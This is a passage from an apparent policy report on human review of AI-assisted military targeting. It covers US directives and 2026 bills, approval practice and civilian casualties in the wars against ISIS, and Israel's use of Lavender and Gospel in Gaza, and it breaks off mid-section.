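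The directive may soon change. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy under which companies must accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they sell to the Pentagon. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon could extend the directive to planning software or weaken its existing rules, and neither change would need a vote in Congress.

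### The civilian harm plan and its staff

The American policy closest to several of the safeguards in the table is the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which does not focus specifically on AI. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved it in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, and Instruction 3000.17 made it standing policy in December 2023.

Under the plan, commands were to set up civilian environment teams of intelligence staff, engineers and specialists in infrastructure and in how local people live. The teams were to tell commanders who and what surrounds a target and how damage would spread, for instance if a bomb cut the power to a hospital. In the warehouse case, such a team might have learned of the newly opened clinic nearby before anyone added it to the no-strike list. The teams would work mostly during planning, so their findings would inform a last look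 but not replace it.

The plan also addresses misidentification separately, with measures against confirmation bias that include training and red teams in the targeting process. These measures apply whether an officer too readily believes a colleague or a program. But the plan does not specify how long a review must take or how many targets a red team must check, so a commander could comply while doing very little.

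Since early 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff assigned to work on civilian harm. Before the cuts, the whole programme had about 200 people across the Pentagon, the commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. About 40 of them worked at the Center, where nine remained after the cuts, a loss of more than three quarters. The Center's figures do not show how many of the other 160 or so people kept their jobs.

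Congress created the Center by statute, so the Pentagon cannot lawfully abolish it by memo, but it can still leave the Center too small to do much. Just Security describes the policy as intact on paper but with drastically diminished resources. One of the 2026 bills, from Senator Mark Kelly, would write into law a civilian harm office within the Pentagon's policy staff. Unless Congress also set a budget or a minimum staff, the Pentagon could shrink that office too.

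### The 2026 bills

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and a few of their provisions resemble the safeguards.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. Because only those outputs would get the extra review, the rule would not catch errors about targets that the program makes with high confidence.

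The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require records of the data behind a target's selection, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. The system would have to show operators the quality and sufficiency of its data in real time or nearly so, for example by displaying a warning that a phone list is a year old. The bill would also require testing with a realistic civilian presence and protect whistleblowers.

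These duties apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. The bill's exemption for programs that only identify potential targets would probably not cover Maven, which also ranks weapons and transmits strike orders. But lawyers could dispute whether Maven is part of a weapon system, and a supplier could try to qualify for the exemption by selling the target-nomination software as a separate product.

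The HALO Act would also make a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". This would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, who would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". During a large campaign, one general could be accountable for a thousand strikes a day. Investigators would know whom to question, but that general probably could not have judged each target.

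The bill would require weapon systems to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and its 2022 plan for carrying them out, both as they stood on 1 January 2025. A later Secretary of Defense could not loosen the legal requirements by revising those documents.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill instead relies almost entirely on three prohibitions, which cover AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement. The Secretary of Defense could waive the third in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a system whose error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. This test would not apply to nomination software, because a person still decides on the strike. A similar test would be useful there, though, because it would force the Pentagon to measure both error rates.

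### The defence authorisation texts

Most of these ideas can become law only through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Four sections of the House and Senate versions bear on targeting software:

- Senate section 1647 would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons, and military AI for targeting, so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It would also require training in how to question or override the software, testing in realistic conditions, and a repository of failures.
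- Senate section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.
- House section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.
- House section 1524 would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force.

Section 1647 is the most detailed. It draws mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Liang notes that it also includes much of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. The section would put into law much of what 3000.09 already requires as policy, so a Secretary could no longer remove those requirements alone.

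Its definition of responsibility suits weapons better than software that recommends targets. A commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Software that only nominates targets uses no force itself, and an officer can always decline to approve a nomination. A decision-support system would therefore meet this requirement even if officers approved every nomination within twenty seconds. The requirements to comply with the law and understand the operational context are more demanding, but the definition does not specify how much of the evidence an officer must see.

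The section would also sort systems into two tiers by risk and set a level of human judgement for each. The Pentagon could require a minimum review time or a second analyst for systems in the upper tier, but the section doesn't oblige it to. The repository would collect near misses as well as failures. If the Pentagon counted strikes that crews called off after spotting civilians as near misses, it would have some of the data needed to judge whether last looks work. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

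The House text is less specific but fits decision-support systems better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the committee's wording covers systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation" (weaponeering means choosing the weapon for a target). These are nearly all the steps between finding a target and bombing it. Clark called the proposal a "big change". But the House leaves the Pentagon to write the rules, including requirements on topics such as human responsibility, audits and training. The two versions could work well together if the House's wider scope were combined with the Senate's more detailed duties.

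### What the texts leave out

Neither version sets a minimum review time, a limit on cases per reviewer or a daily cap on the targets a force may approve. The American military tends to resist limits on the pace or scale of its operations, according to Just Security. The proposals also give little guidance on where in the targeting process human judgement matters most. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the likely effects on civilians before a force starts using an AI system, or a later review of how the system contributed to civilian deaths.

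If the Senate version became law, the officer reviewing the warehouse would have been trained to challenge the software, and investigators could later find out why the program selected the building. The officer could still approve the strike in twenty seconds, based on two reports that rely on the same phone list. The bill would not require anyone to check the yard for people just before the strike, beyond what the law of armed conflict already requires.

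A reasonable argument against writing a fixed review time into law is that it would be especially hard to adjust. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports legislative oversight of targeting software but thinks the challenge will be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to set its own review times and caseloads for each type of target, report them to the armed services committees and explain any change. That would address Bender's concern and still provide a standard for checking a commander's practice.

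### The final bill in December 2026

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Their opposition to the war delayed a bill that contained many of their party's proposals on military AI.

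In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to include robust limits in the final act. Negotiators normally merge the two versions, and both chambers vote on the result in December or January before it goes to the president.

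*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add limits on chip sales to China, and that Bloomberg expected them to release the package as soon as that week. None of the four sections was yet law. Negotiators can drop a section even when both chambers want something similar, so the earlier texts show what Congress considered but don't establish what it will enact.

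### Britain, the Netherlands and NATO

Britain's binding policy on military AI covers decision-support systems. The Ministry of Defence issued the policy, a directive called JSP 936, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to assess the ethical risks of their AI systems and name senior officers responsible for them. These duties concern managing a system over its lifetime. They could lead a unit to limit how many nominations an officer reviews, but the directive sets no such limit. The ministry's red-teaming handbook is guidance, so commanders don't have to use it on target lists.

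The Netherlands and several of its allies have used a stronger safeguard in coalition air campaigns. A national officer, often called the red card holder, can refuse a strike by that country's aircraft even if the coalition's commander wants it. However, the coalition may give the target to another country's aircraft, and the officer may depend on the coalition's own intelligence rather than independent evidence.

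NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability and the reduction of bias. The principles cover decision-support software as well as weapons, but only state what members intend to do. NATO's targeting doctrine has more practical effect because it includes the quality-control step in which staff assess sources. Each member still has its own legal obligations and can add national restrictions. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so members with different rules may soon use the same software to approve targets.

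### Israel's stated procedures

In 2024 the Israeli military told journalists that its orders require analysts to check independently whether a proposed target meets the legal definition and any additional military restrictions. If officers follow them, these orders amount to an independent corroboration rule specifically for software output, which goes further than the American targeting rules.

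The orders are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether "independent" means a different source, a different analyst or only a second look at the same file. They also cannot tell whether the required checks vary with the target's rank or the expected number of civilian deaths. The military's statement is evidence of its official policy, but only approval records could show how analysts applied it.

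### United Nations and multilateral texts

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. It affirms that international law applies to such AI throughout a system's life and invites states to submit their views. It does not bind states and contains no procedure for approving targets. Longer-running UN talks in Geneva focus on autonomous weapons, which generally excludes systems that leave the decision to a person.

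The most relevant multilateral text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states agree to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems, but it is voluntary and has no inspectors. Training also does little to make up for a lack of time, since a well-trained officer with twenty seconds per target may know what to check but not have time to check it.

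### What remains secret

The largest unknown for the United States is the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon reportedly approved in April 2026, which may have made several American entries in the table out of date. Rules of engagement, which are usually secret, could also contain minimum checks, and engineers may have built a hard stop into a program without announcing it. So the lack of a published review time does not prove that no unit has one. Still, officials who defended their procedures over Gaza and Iran had good reason to mention such a rule if one existed.

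Secrecy about minimum review times is easier to justify for mobile targets than for fixed ones. If an enemy knew that every strike on a mobile launcher required a four-minute review, launcher crews would know how long they could safely stay in the open. A published minimum for warehouses, homes and other fixed targets would help the enemy much less, because those targets cannot move.

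## What happened to approval rules in Iraq and Syria

From 2014 the United States and its allies fought Islamic State (ISIS) largely from the air, under written rules for approving each strike. Drone crews, analysts and allied fighters nominated most of the targets without help from AI. The al-Baghdadi operation, in which US forces used Maven, came after ISIS had lost its last territory. The campaign is therefore a test of how a fast pace of operations affects approval rules when people choose the targets.

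### From a general in Florida to troops at the front

Early in the campaign, nearly every strike that might endanger civilians needed formal approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command, in Tampa, Florida. To speed up the process, the Pentagon was letting commanders closer to the fighting approve some of the riskiest strikes by April 2016, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016).

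Most strikes went through a strike cell, a remote operations centre with pilots, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, describes two routes to approval. For a deliberate strike, analysts often filmed the target for weeks or months and ran a computerised collateral damage estimate. A dynamic strike took minutes or hours, and the estimate could be someone's impression of a video feed. The overwhelming majority of strikes were dynamic, and deliberate ones became rarer over time.

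In December 2016, two months into the battle for Mosul, the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that let some coalition troops call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell. Until then, American advisers on the ground had needed approval from a command centre in Baghdad. Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) reports that a coalition spokesman confirmed the directive adjusted the rules of engagement. The Pentagon denied that the rules had changed, according to the headline of Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. These statements could both be true if the definition of a lawful target stayed the same but fewer people had to check whether a particular building met it.

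Fast strikes in support of allied fighters had worked well earlier in the Syrian town of Kobani. Tarini, Haberman and Zeman (2021), in *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, count 663 strikes around the town between October 2014 and January 2015, in support of Kurdish fighters. American officials denied having any air controllers there. But Kobani's civilians had fled and its defenders held easily identified sectors, whereas many civilians in Mosul and Raqqa were still at home or sheltering with neighbours.

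### The casualty files

Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military casualty assessments through information requests and lawsuits. *"Mistakes" in War* draws on the same files. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact place and people who had been there. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal had published an earlier ground survey in 2017.

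Misidentification and failure to detect civilians both appeared less often in the files than at the sites. Misidentification was a factor in 4 percent of the cases in the files, but at the sites it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of the cases in the files, compared with 37 percent at the sites, where it accounted for nearly three quarters of the casualties. One strike can have several causes. Places where reporters can find survivors may not be typical, but the gap is consistent with military records understating misidentification.

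A case from November 2016 closely resembles the hypothetical warehouse. A special operations task force received a report of an ISIS explosives factory in a village north of Raqqa. Its operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. Two trucks left the compound, stopped at ISIS checkpoints and visited a building with past links to the group. When a strike on one truck seemed to set off further explosions, the team got approval to hit three buildings. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of images suggested that the factory was probably a cotton gin. The team had interpreted the bags, the route and the flashes in light of the original report, so they were not the separate pieces of evidence they appeared to be.

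In March 2017, strikes on targets that could wait killed at least 10 civilians in Tabqa, west of Raqqa. The intelligence on each of two supposed headquarters was a single report from months earlier. One file warned that there was insufficient evidence that only ISIS used the building, but the military had already taken the building off a restricted-target list. Analysts had one minute of video of the first building and less than two of the second. Commanders had deliberately delayed the strikes until allied forces were advancing on the town, so they had months to look for a second source.

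A last look at the target sometimes led operators to hold fire. In Mosul in March 2017, they twice called off an attack on a mortar position because civilians had come into view. They fired on a later attempt, and shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart. More than half of the credible cases involved someone who entered the area after the weapon's release, although these cases accounted for only 10 percent of acknowledged casualties. In other cases, analysts looked for civilians for as little as 11 seconds. Surveillance drones were scarce, particularly in the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

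Haste does not explain all the errors. In Khan's ground sample, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. This suggests that sending more cases through the slower procedure would not have solved the problem, at least if the planners relied on a single old report. But files about alleged casualties cannot be used to calculate the error rate of either procedure, because they leave out the strikes that nobody complained about.

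### RAND's study of Raqqa

Allied Syrian fighters, mainly the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), took Raqqa from ISIS between June and October 2017 with American air and artillery support. The Pentagon later asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to study the harm to civilians. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and read thousands of pages of strike logs and casualty assessments. RAND describes the work in Raqqa-SL's *Civilian Casualties*.

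They found that the vast majority of airstrikes were dynamic. SDF fighters pinned down by snipers would call for help, which often left American planners only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians. The planners had few informants in the city, and their drones could not detect families in basements. The SDF was short of fighters and often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than search it for one sniper.

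Some of the danger to civilians came from decisions that no officer reviewing a single strike could undo. According to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*, RAND found that the coalition surrounded Raqqa to shorten the campaign, which pushed ISIS deeper into the city and left civilians no safe corridors. The coalition also kept its ground forces small, so it knew less about who was in the buildings it struck.

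Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND found the Pentagon had followed its own policies, some of which went further than the law of war requires. RAND did not accuse anyone of breaking that law. Officers can therefore comply with the rules and still cause harm that better planning would have avoided. RAND's findings and Khan's helped prompt the 2022 civilian harm plan.

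### Why the counts differ

Official counts of civilian deaths are far lower than independent ones, both for the campaign as a whole and for individual strikes and battles. When Khan's study appeared, the military acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. The monitoring group Airwars had put the toll for August 2017 alone at up to 1,062, according to Time.

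| Place and date | Civilians killed, US military's count | Civilians killed, independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Near Mosul University, June 2016 | 0 (2 wounded) | 5 |
| Tokhar, Syria, July 2016 | 7 to 24 | More than 120 |
| Zerai district, Mosul, January 2017 | 0 until 2020 | 16 |
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | 178 | 744 identified, about 1,600 estimated |

The independent figures in the first three rows come from Khan. For Raqqa, the figure of 744 counts people whom outside groups had identified. The higher estimate comes from Amnesty International and Airwars, which had verified 641 deaths by 2019, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). The higher estimate is less certain than a list of names, but such a list omits anyone whose relatives also died or fled.

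Much of the difference comes from how each side investigated. In the 1,311 assessments that Khan read, military investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mainly on video, which rarely shows bodies under rubble. In the Zerai case, investigators dismissed the reported deaths after watching 82 seconds of footage. They rejected many other reports because they found no matching strike in their logs, which were often incomplete.

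RAND found that officials investigating Raqqa also applied a stricter standard than the written one. Policy required an investigation if American forces had more likely than not killed a civilian, but officials wanted a "smoking gun". They dismissed reports of deaths at a school near the city because images showed no clear sign of civilians in the rubble. Human Rights Watch interviewed survivors there and listed 40 of the dead by name.

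Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed such strikes, defends the military in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that outside groups often rely on social media, anonymous tips and enemy disinformation. He adds that people on the ground may not know whose aircraft bombed them, since Russia and the Syrian government were bombing too. This is a fair caution about raw allegations, but it doesn't explain a pattern in Khan's data. When a credible case began with a ground investigation by journalists or aid groups, the official toll roughly matched theirs. In the other cases, reporters who visited the sites found nearly twice as many dead as the military had acknowledged.

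### Self-defence and Talon Anvil

American forces could avoid the slower approval process by invoking self-defence. Their standing rules let a commander respond to an attack or the imminent threat of one, and this protection can extend to allied forces. Bryant defends the exception, arguing that other approvals could take hours, days or even weeks, which is too long for troops under fire.

A secret strike cell called Talon Anvil reportedly turned this exception into its normal procedure. The cell worked in three shifts around the clock and directed a significant portion of the air war in Syria. According to The Week, The New York Times reported in December 2021 that the highest-ranking enlisted member on duty from the Army's Delta Force special operations unit, often a sergeant, held the power to order strikes. The newspaper also reported that the cell came to claim self-defence for nearly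 every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting, and so faced little questioning.

Bryant rejects both charges. He maintains that a senior officer always gave final approval or delegated it to a subordinate commander, and that enlisted troops never had that authority. He also argues that a distant threat can be imminent, since a gun many miles away can be within range of friendly troops. That example is persuasive, but Bryant also counts an enemy commander who is responsible for past attacks and is organising more as an imminent threat. If that is enough for self-defence, the exception could cover many of the people a force would normally handle as deliberate targets.

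Margulies concludes that certain units relied too heavily on self-defence claims and so sidestepped limits set by senior commanders and civilian officials. He cites a 2016 article by Gary Corn, a former Joint Chiefs lawyer, who argued that units had sometimes interpreted the self-defence rules too aggressively. Corn raised this concern five years before the reports about Talon Anvil.

People who worked with Talon Anvil told The New York Times that it often bypassed procedures meant to protect civilians. An analyst who recorded strike video told Khan that superior officers often had cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. In Khan's account, the analyst did not name a unit. Khan found that missing documents and thin explanations in the casualty files were often associated with Talon Anvil, which makes the cell's self-defence claims hard to check.

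### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, ISIS fighters cornered in the Syrian town of Baghuz counterattacked, and the SDF asked for air support. According to Khan, Talon Anvil ordered the strike that followed, which killed dozens of civilians. Promethean's *Classified 2019 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed dozens of innocent civilians* (2021), citing The New York Times, states that a military lawyer reported the strike up the chain of command as a possible violation of the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon's inspector general also received a hotline complaint in August 2019 and later closed it as unsubstantiated.

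The Secretary of Defense ordered a new review in November 2021, after The New York Times published its investigation. General Michael Garrett and a committee of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. The public summary, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. It concluded that the American ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas, and that he had relied on data that was not fully accurate through no fault of his own.

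The Pentagon said the 2019 strike in Syria killed 52 enemies and four civilians and wounded 15 other civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Of those 19 civilians, 12 were women and seven were children.

Garrett did fault officers for afterwards missing the deadlines for two reports, and he found that nobody took the administrative steps that would have put the case into the Pentagon's reports to Congress. He found no intent to conceal anything. According to Common Dreams (2022), one of those involved disagreed, telling reporters that they and their colleagues believed there had been no reporting at all. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for publishing only a summary, which leaves outsiders unable to weigh the evidence.

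The self-defence claim was stronger at Baghuz than in the other strikes that critics describe, because ISIS was attacking. But Garrett's findings cover only that day's strikes, so they do not establish whether Talon Anvil applied the exception too broadly elsewhere.

### What delegation gained

Commanders who supported delegation argued that allied troops needed help quickly. The coalition's spokesman said in 2017 that the new arrangement kept strikes highly precise and made them more responsive. Military Times noted that Iraqi forces had gained ground faster since Townsend's directive. An American brigade commander at Mosul was pleased that he and others had received authority to call for fire so that Iraqi troops could advance, according to the U.S. Army's *Task force commander recalls assisting Iraqi troops in drive on Mosul*. Townsend told Time that the coalition could have done nothing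 more to protect civilians in Mosul, and blamed ISIS for endangering them.

Faster strikes plausibly saved allied soldiers and ended some battles sooner, which could also have spared civilians living under ISIS. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how many soldiers were saved or how many days of fighting were avoided. Iraqi forces may also have advanced faster for other reasons.

A 2018 Joint Staff review, quoted by Bryant, supports the military on one point, concluding that delegating authority did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties. However, the review relied on interviews, and two members of the study group, including Lewis, objected in a footnote that this method would probably miss misidentifications, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*. Delegation could also have increased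 casualties indirectly by making more strikes possible, even if each strike was as careful as before.

### How cases escape a rule

Each approval rule applies to a category of strikes, so someone has to decide which category a strike belongs to. If the people who want the strike make that decision, they can avoid a demanding rule without breaking or changing it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, that a full review stops 80 percent of the wrong ones, and that a quick self-defence review stops 20 percent. If one case in ten gets the quick review, about 26 wrong strikes go ahead. If nine in ten do, the number rises to 74. An inspector who audited only the full reviews would miss this increase, because those reviews would still stop 80 percent of the wrong nominations they covered.

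Cases could also escape the rules without a claim of self-defence. In February 2017 the military removed a hospital in Mosul from its no-strike list after concluding that only ISIS used it. Analysts had seen images of children there but judged that striking at night would address the risk to them. The strike killed four civilians. The school near Raqqa shows that cases could also escape the rules after a strike, because officials no longer had to investigate a report once they had called it "not credible".

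Planners can also adjust a plan until it meets the approval rule. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, under a national rule that barred any strike expected to kill civilians. American planners tried different munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. Such a rule should encourage planners to choose a less destructive bomb, but this plan failed to account for the explosives in the factory, and displaced families were living in abandoned buildings nearby. A secondary explosion killed as many as 70 people.

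A force could make reclassification harder by having someone outside the strike team confirm each change of category, before the strike if there is time and within a day if there is not. For every self-defence claim, the team would record which friendly unit was in danger, how far away it was, what the threat was, and when a drone first saw the target. The team would need a good explanation for a self-defence claim first made after a drone had watched the target for three hours. Commanders should also track the share of strikes that take the quick route. A jump from 10 to 90 percent could reflect a sudden enemy offensive, but if the front line has barely moved, crews have more likely found an easier way to get approval.

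## What happened to approval rules in Gaza

The Israeli high command loosened its approval rules in Gaza by order, whereas American units in Iraq and Syria could avoid a strict rule by putting a strike in a category with a looser one. It issued the order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led fighters began an attack that killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking militants and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, revealed the order. The military acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed after the attack, but disputes much of what soldiers have said about how officers approved targets.

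### The programs and the witnesses

The reporting covers three programs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, reports that Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. Lavender suggests people as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a wanted person enters the family home.

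Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's article for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, a figure that does not measure how many were attacked.

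All six officers were anonymous. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian, so that newspaper's report on Lavender is not separate confirmation. The New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most were also anonymous, but the reporters reviewed dozens of military records and checked the content of the orders with officers familiar with those orders. The evidence about civilian-death limits is therefore stronger than the evidence about review times.

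| Safeguard | Before 7 October 2023 | Reported early in the war | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | A lengthy check of each person | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | One officer |
| Corroboration | Analysts cross-checked membership, rank and address | In some units, a Lavender listing was enough | Several officers in one investigation, three in the other |
| Expected civilian deaths | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20 for any militant | A military order |
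| Approver | Mid-ranking officers had much less latitude | Mid-ranking officers, for most strikes | The same order |
| Re-check that the target is present | Confirmation in real time | Often a gap of hours before the strike | Eight officers, and several incidents |

### Twenty seconds and one question

In earlier wars, the Israeli military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Officers first had to confirm that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find the address, and know when the person was there. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which recounts The Guardian's report, adds that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed off on it. These checks were manageable for a few dozen commanders but became much harder when the military decided that every Hamas fighter was a target, regardless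 of rank.

According to +972 Magazine, officers at first checked Lavender's output. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged 90 percent of the results correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the program. After that, the magazine's sources said, officers had to treat its output essentially as an order, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence behind it.

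For junior militants, the remaining check was whether the person was a man, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. An officer identified as B. could tell this from the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice would catch a phone that had passed to a wife or sister, but not the errors that B. considered most common.

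The sample check is a real safeguard, but the army seems to have misused it. If 10 percent of the 37,000 were wrongly identified, that would be about 3,700 people, nearly all of them outside the sample. The army used the result as the reason to check individuals less, rather than to search for those people.

The 10 percent figure may also be too low. Analysts reportedly checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which could include a police officer who works for the Hamas government but is not a lawful target for that alone. Elsewhere, the investigation describes the 10 percent as people outside the military wing, so it is unclear what the analysts counted as correct. B. also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold added more police officers and civil defence workers, and an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply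 at a lower one.

The witnesses do not entirely agree about timing. The army reportedly approved Lavender's wider use after two weeks, but an officer identified as E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another source said the list grew most a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The witnesses may have served in different units. Kingsley found that verification varied between units, and that some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing them discuss their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a Lavender listing was enough.

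The military may have had enough staff for longer reviews. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the number of targets struck by 14 December at more than 22,000, an average of over 320 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken about seven officers working eight-hour shifts, and reviewing each for an hour would have taken about 40. Hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets at the time. The real need would have been higher, perhaps several times higher, because some days were busier than average and reviewers would also have spent time on nominations they refused. One officer who defended the practice told Abraham that war leaves no time to investigate every target. But the officer also described it as a matter of priorities, since for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

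### Limits that moved by order

Israeli protocols set four levels of risk to civilians: no deaths, up to 5, up to 10 and up to 20. The highest level became the standard on 7 October. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, or if they expected to exceed the limit. Senior generals, and sometimes politicians, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians.

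+972 Magazine gives slightly different numbers. One of its sources remembered a limit of 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another remembered 15. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and then rose again. The officers described a fixed number set by their superiors, and said that nobody weighed the value of killing a particular junior militant against the expected harm. An officer identified as A. said that the military's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for such a high limit. If that is right, the lawyers approved a category of strikes once instead of judging each strike.

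A separate order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a cap, but a West Point professor whom the newspaper consulted warned that officers might read it as a quota. The high command removed the limit two days later.

Orders also tightened the limits. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all such strikes. Even then, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer, a limit far above the pre-war norm.

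Commanders could lower Lavender's threshold, widen the definition of a Hamas operative, raise the number of civilians an officer could endanger and let a more junior officer decide, all without removing the requirement for human approval. These changes left the approving officer with less to decide. An officer could correctly find that the target was male and that the predicted deaths were below 20, and still approve a strike on the wrong man.

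The software was only part of the cause. The order of 7 October came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender, and the new limits applied equally to targets that analysts had found by hand. The software increased the number of targets, and a higher limit matters much more when there are tens of thousands of people to apply it to.

The strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, show how much difference the orders alone made. In August 2014, Israeli officers phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning before bombing the house. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The order of 7 October made these "roof knocks" optional, and officers said they became rare. Three days after the order, a strike without warning killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, according to a surviving brother. Independent corroboration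 would not have saved the relatives, because the military had identified the right man. A warning might have saved them, but it might also have let al-Najjar escape again.

### Civilians the model missed

To estimate how many civilians were in a building, officers once relied on extensive surveillance of it. According to 17 soldiers and officials, they now routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

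expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of residents still in the sector.

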